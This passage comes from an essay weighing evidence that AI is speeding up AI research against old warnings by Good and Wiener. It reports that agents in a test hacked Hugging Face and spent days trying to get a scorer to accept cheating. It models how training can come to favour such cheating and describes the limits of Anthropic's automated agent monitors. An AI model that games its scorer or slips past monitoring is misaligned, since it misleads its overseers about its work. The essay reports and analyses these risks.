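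The doubling is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the tests, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that the index measures tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress may have been unusually slow in METR's comparison period. METR also thought the figure could be too low if automating more of the research speeds it up further.

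The result depends heavily on unreleased models. Anthropic's technical report on its Haiku 5.5 model gave a figure of 1.7, and METR got a higher one by adding these newer models. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that the September report on Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 or more. He also quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who read the new evidence as showing that Anthropic had already crossed its own safety policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

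Good expected the explosion to begin with a machine that surpassed people in every intellectual activity. If METR is right, a considerable acceleration has begun with much weaker machines, which mainly assist human researchers and still cannot make the most important contributions to training by themselves. In May, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic's February case about the risks of automated research for not properly considering substantial acceleration before full automation, and for relying on a staff survey that provided little evidence.

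### Whether the loop sustains itself

If better tools doubled everyone's productivity once, progress would be twice as fast but would not keep getting faster. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion depends on each improvement contributing enough to the next to keep progress accelerating.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out how large that contribution has to be. They quote Good's claim that there would "unquestionably be an intelligence explosion" and reply that one may not follow if new ideas become harder to find or some other input runs short. They ask whether progress could keep accelerating without growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs.

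Their model follows a loop. Better algorithms produce more capable models, more capable models do more effective research, and the research produces better algorithms. They measure an algorithm's efficiency by how little computing power it needs to reach a given level of ability. The loop sustains an acceleration if

return to research × extra research per index point × 6.5 > 1.

The return to research is the growth in algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth in research effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year, which gives a return of 1. The 6.5 comes from how scores on the Epoch index have risen with computing power. At that rate, making algorithms 1 per cent more efficient adds about 0.065 points. The condition is therefore met if a model that scores one point higher increases research productivity by more than 1/6.5,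 or about 15 per cent.

Cunningham and colleagues then roughly estimate the actual increase. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was not clear that AI helped engineers at all. By 2026 Anthropic's staff were reporting that a newer model made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, compounded. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the true value may be lower still.

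At 9 per cent, a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms eventually leads to a further 0.6 per cent, then 0.36 per cent, and so on. The gains shrink towards zero, and their total approaches 2.5 per cent. At 15 per cent, each gain would be about as large as the one before.

Survey results have since become more dramatic. In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff said its best internal model made them around 12 times as productive. An increase of 15 per cent a point would give a little over ninefold at 16 points, which was Opus 4.8's lead over 3.7 Sonnet, and twelvefold at about 18 points. The new model is probably more than 18 points ahead of 3.7 Sonnet, so a twelvefold gain probably falls short of that rate. METR also considered the polls very weak evidence. Staff answered them with little effort, and one person's gain is not the same as a gain for the whole company.

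METR's doubling is compatible with the estimate by Cunningham and colleagues. METR found that the growth of computing power had not sped up, not that it had stopped. A self-sustaining acceleration would have to continue even if computing power stopped growing. The two works are not fully independent, however, because Tom Cunningham, lead author of the economic study, works at METR.

Several obstacles could keep the loop weak. Researchers need computers to test their ideas, and a capable model cannot make up for a shortage of them indefinitely. Some algorithmic improvements help only when companies train larger models, so they may achieve little if computing power stops growing. AI may also become very good at research problems with clear answers but remain poor at making major breakthroughs. METR saw no sign of a serious obstacle over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about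 this several times during the assessment and had no confidence in the conclusion.

Cunningham and colleagues expect the value of each extra point to rise, because the latest models help researchers far more than early ones did. Their estimate is therefore a reason to doubt that the loop sustains itself now, but a weak basis for predicting whether it will in 2027.

Other recent work is similarly cautious. Wen (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed experiments in which systems improve themselves. Wen found that in limited settings some also improve how they produce later improvements, which Good had called learning how to learn, but concluded that the experiments do not yet establish unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, found that no system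 that companies have disclosed sets its own research agenda or designs its own successor.

Good was right that machines could help to improve machines, and that this could speed up progress. But nobody has shown that each improvement leads to enough further improvement to produce the intelligence explosion he considered certain.

### Models that pursue the test score

Wiener feared that a machine trained on war games would win on points while sacrificing everything its makers cared about. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July. As Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, summarised it, the agents worked for days to make the scorer accept cheating.

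Wiener's machine would have played the war game by its rules, and the fault lay in what the rules left out. The agents went further and tried to influence the scoring itself. Better rules would have helped Wiener's generals, but they are not enough if the player can interfere with the person or program that applies them. Samuel's program could not do this because it could only move pieces on a board.

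An agent does not need a will of its own to behave like this. Suppose training gives an agent 1 point for a result that the scorer accepts and takes away 1 point when the scorer catches it cheating. Honest work succeeds 40 per cent of the time and otherwise earns nothing, so it is worth 0.4 points on average. If the scorer accepts 60 per cent of cheats, cheating is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and training will favour honest work. Now suppose the agent becomes more capable. It succeeds honestly half the time, but the scorer accepts 80 per cent of its cheats. Honest work is worth 0.5 and cheating is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The penalty has not changed, but training now favours cheating. (All the figures are invented.)

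The example shows how growing ability can turn an adequate scoring rule into a bad one without anyone changing the rule. It does not establish that this happened in July. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to find out in such cases whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour or whether it emerged unexpectedly. If training rewarded cheating, the July case closely resembles Wiener's badly scored war game, but it is a better example of unplanned capability growth if the behaviour appeared without any such reward.

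Samuel would probably have pointed out that people set up the test and gave the agents their goal. But the incident suggests that giving a machine the right purpose is harder than setting a thermostat, even for a company with strong reasons to get it right.

The problem also affects the evidence on Good's loop. METR and Anthropic measure progress mostly by test scores. If models' scores improve more than their ability to do the work, research will seem to have accelerated more than it has.

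### Companies instead of the armed forces

Military offices paid for the perceptron and Shakey, but companies now build the most capable models and supply much of what the public knows about them. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) notes that President Trump's administration has encouraged these companies to police themselves, and that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when it invited METR in.

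It is hard to say which way a company's interests bias the evidence about its own research. Investors may like to hear that the research is speeding up, but the same news may lead governments to regulate it. IBM's interests raised a similar question about Samuel's reassurances.

The reasons for secrecy have changed too. SAGE's programmers had trouble getting documents because the Air Force had classified them. METR saw a great deal, but Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. His argument is reasonable, but outsiders still have to trust METR's judgement about evidence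 they cannot see.

Companies face a milder form of the competitive pressure that Cade described between nations, since a company that slows its research may fall behind. But when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the industry to slow down, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, according to The Indian Express. Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed. Carrying out a slowdown is much harder than supporting one, and each company would need some way to check that its rivals were also slowing down, which is harder when most of the evidence has been removed from a report.

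### Learned behaviour and the time to intervene

Even the patched programs that worried Weizenbaum consisted of rules that an engineer could in principle read. A trained model has no equivalent list of rules, so researchers have to experiment on it to find out how it works. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that changes in a model's behaviour and changes in its internal mechanisms can follow different patterns. A test of behaviour may therefore miss an important change inside the model, and a study of its mechanisms may miss an important change in behaviour.

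Companies therefore rely a good deal on monitoring their models. In August, about 30,000 of Anthropic's agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checked every action before the agent took it, usually within seconds, and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system reviewed the agents' work afterwards and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automatic checks. People looked at about 50 of the most serious.

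A person saw about one in 2,000 of the marked transcripts. Wiener worried that people would not be able to intervene in time. Anthropic lets a monitoring program do most of the stopping, which solves the problem of speed if the program recognises trouble. It helps less against misbehaviour that nobody has thought to look for, and Wiener raised the same objection to failsafe devices.

The stakes are different from those in his war game, since a research agent cannot launch a missile and people can usually correct bad code. But Sarma and colleagues point out that these agents have an insider's access to a laboratory's most sensitive code, data and models, and that someone who took control of one could subtly influence the systems it helps to build. An error of that sort might last longer than a false alarm at NORAD, because there would be no radar data to check it against.

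### What people conclude from the history

Some people take the old warnings as a reason to discount the new ones. The investor Marc Andreessen argued in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) that every important new technology has caused a moral panic, and that the present panic is not the first one about AI. He acknowledged that a panic may contain some valid concerns.

The record supports skepticism about these fears. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine before 2000 and once guessed that the first two would make contact by satellite in 1978. *Life* attributed to Minsky a prediction of human-level intelligence by 1978. People also read too much into early results. Samuel's checkers program beat Robert Nealey and gained a reputation that its later games did not justify. Today's test scores could also lead people to overestimate machines, particularly if the tests reward what is easy to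 check.

Others conclude that the warnings were right but early. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell treated Wiener's warning about purpose as an early statement of a problem that AI researchers still have to solve. Way Into AI's newsletter *What mattered · week 47* (2026) says Good's loop "has moved from thought experiment to evidence", but adds that most of the evidence still comes from the laboratories.

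The view that the old fears were early rather than wrong fits Wiener better than Good. Wiener's warning was conditional and had no date, so it isn't disproved by the 60 years that have passed. Good gave dates that turned out to be wrong. His argument can still be sound, but almost any failed forecast can be excused as "early" unless someone says what would show it was false.

Recent forecasters have erred in both directions. According to Way Into AI, *AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast of very rapid progress, moved its dates later during 2025 and then sharply earlier. In November 2026 it predicted that AI would surpass the best human experts between September 2027 and September 2028. It gave METR's report as the main reason for thinking that a superhuman AI researcher would most likely arrive in 2027, but a largely censored report and a single company are limited evidence for that prediction. Ryan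 Greenblatt, on the other hand, had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, thezvi reports, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. These forecasters could not have learned which mistake they were making from past alarms, whether those were false or early.

Direct measurement would be more useful, and Cunningham and colleagues suggest a controlled trial of how much extra capability raises productivity. A company could, for instance, randomly assign its research teams an older or a newer model and compare how much research they do. If the newer model scored one point higher and its users did much less than 15 per cent more research, that would be evidence against a self-sustaining loop at present. If they did considerably more, it would be harder to dismiss Good's argument as another old fear.
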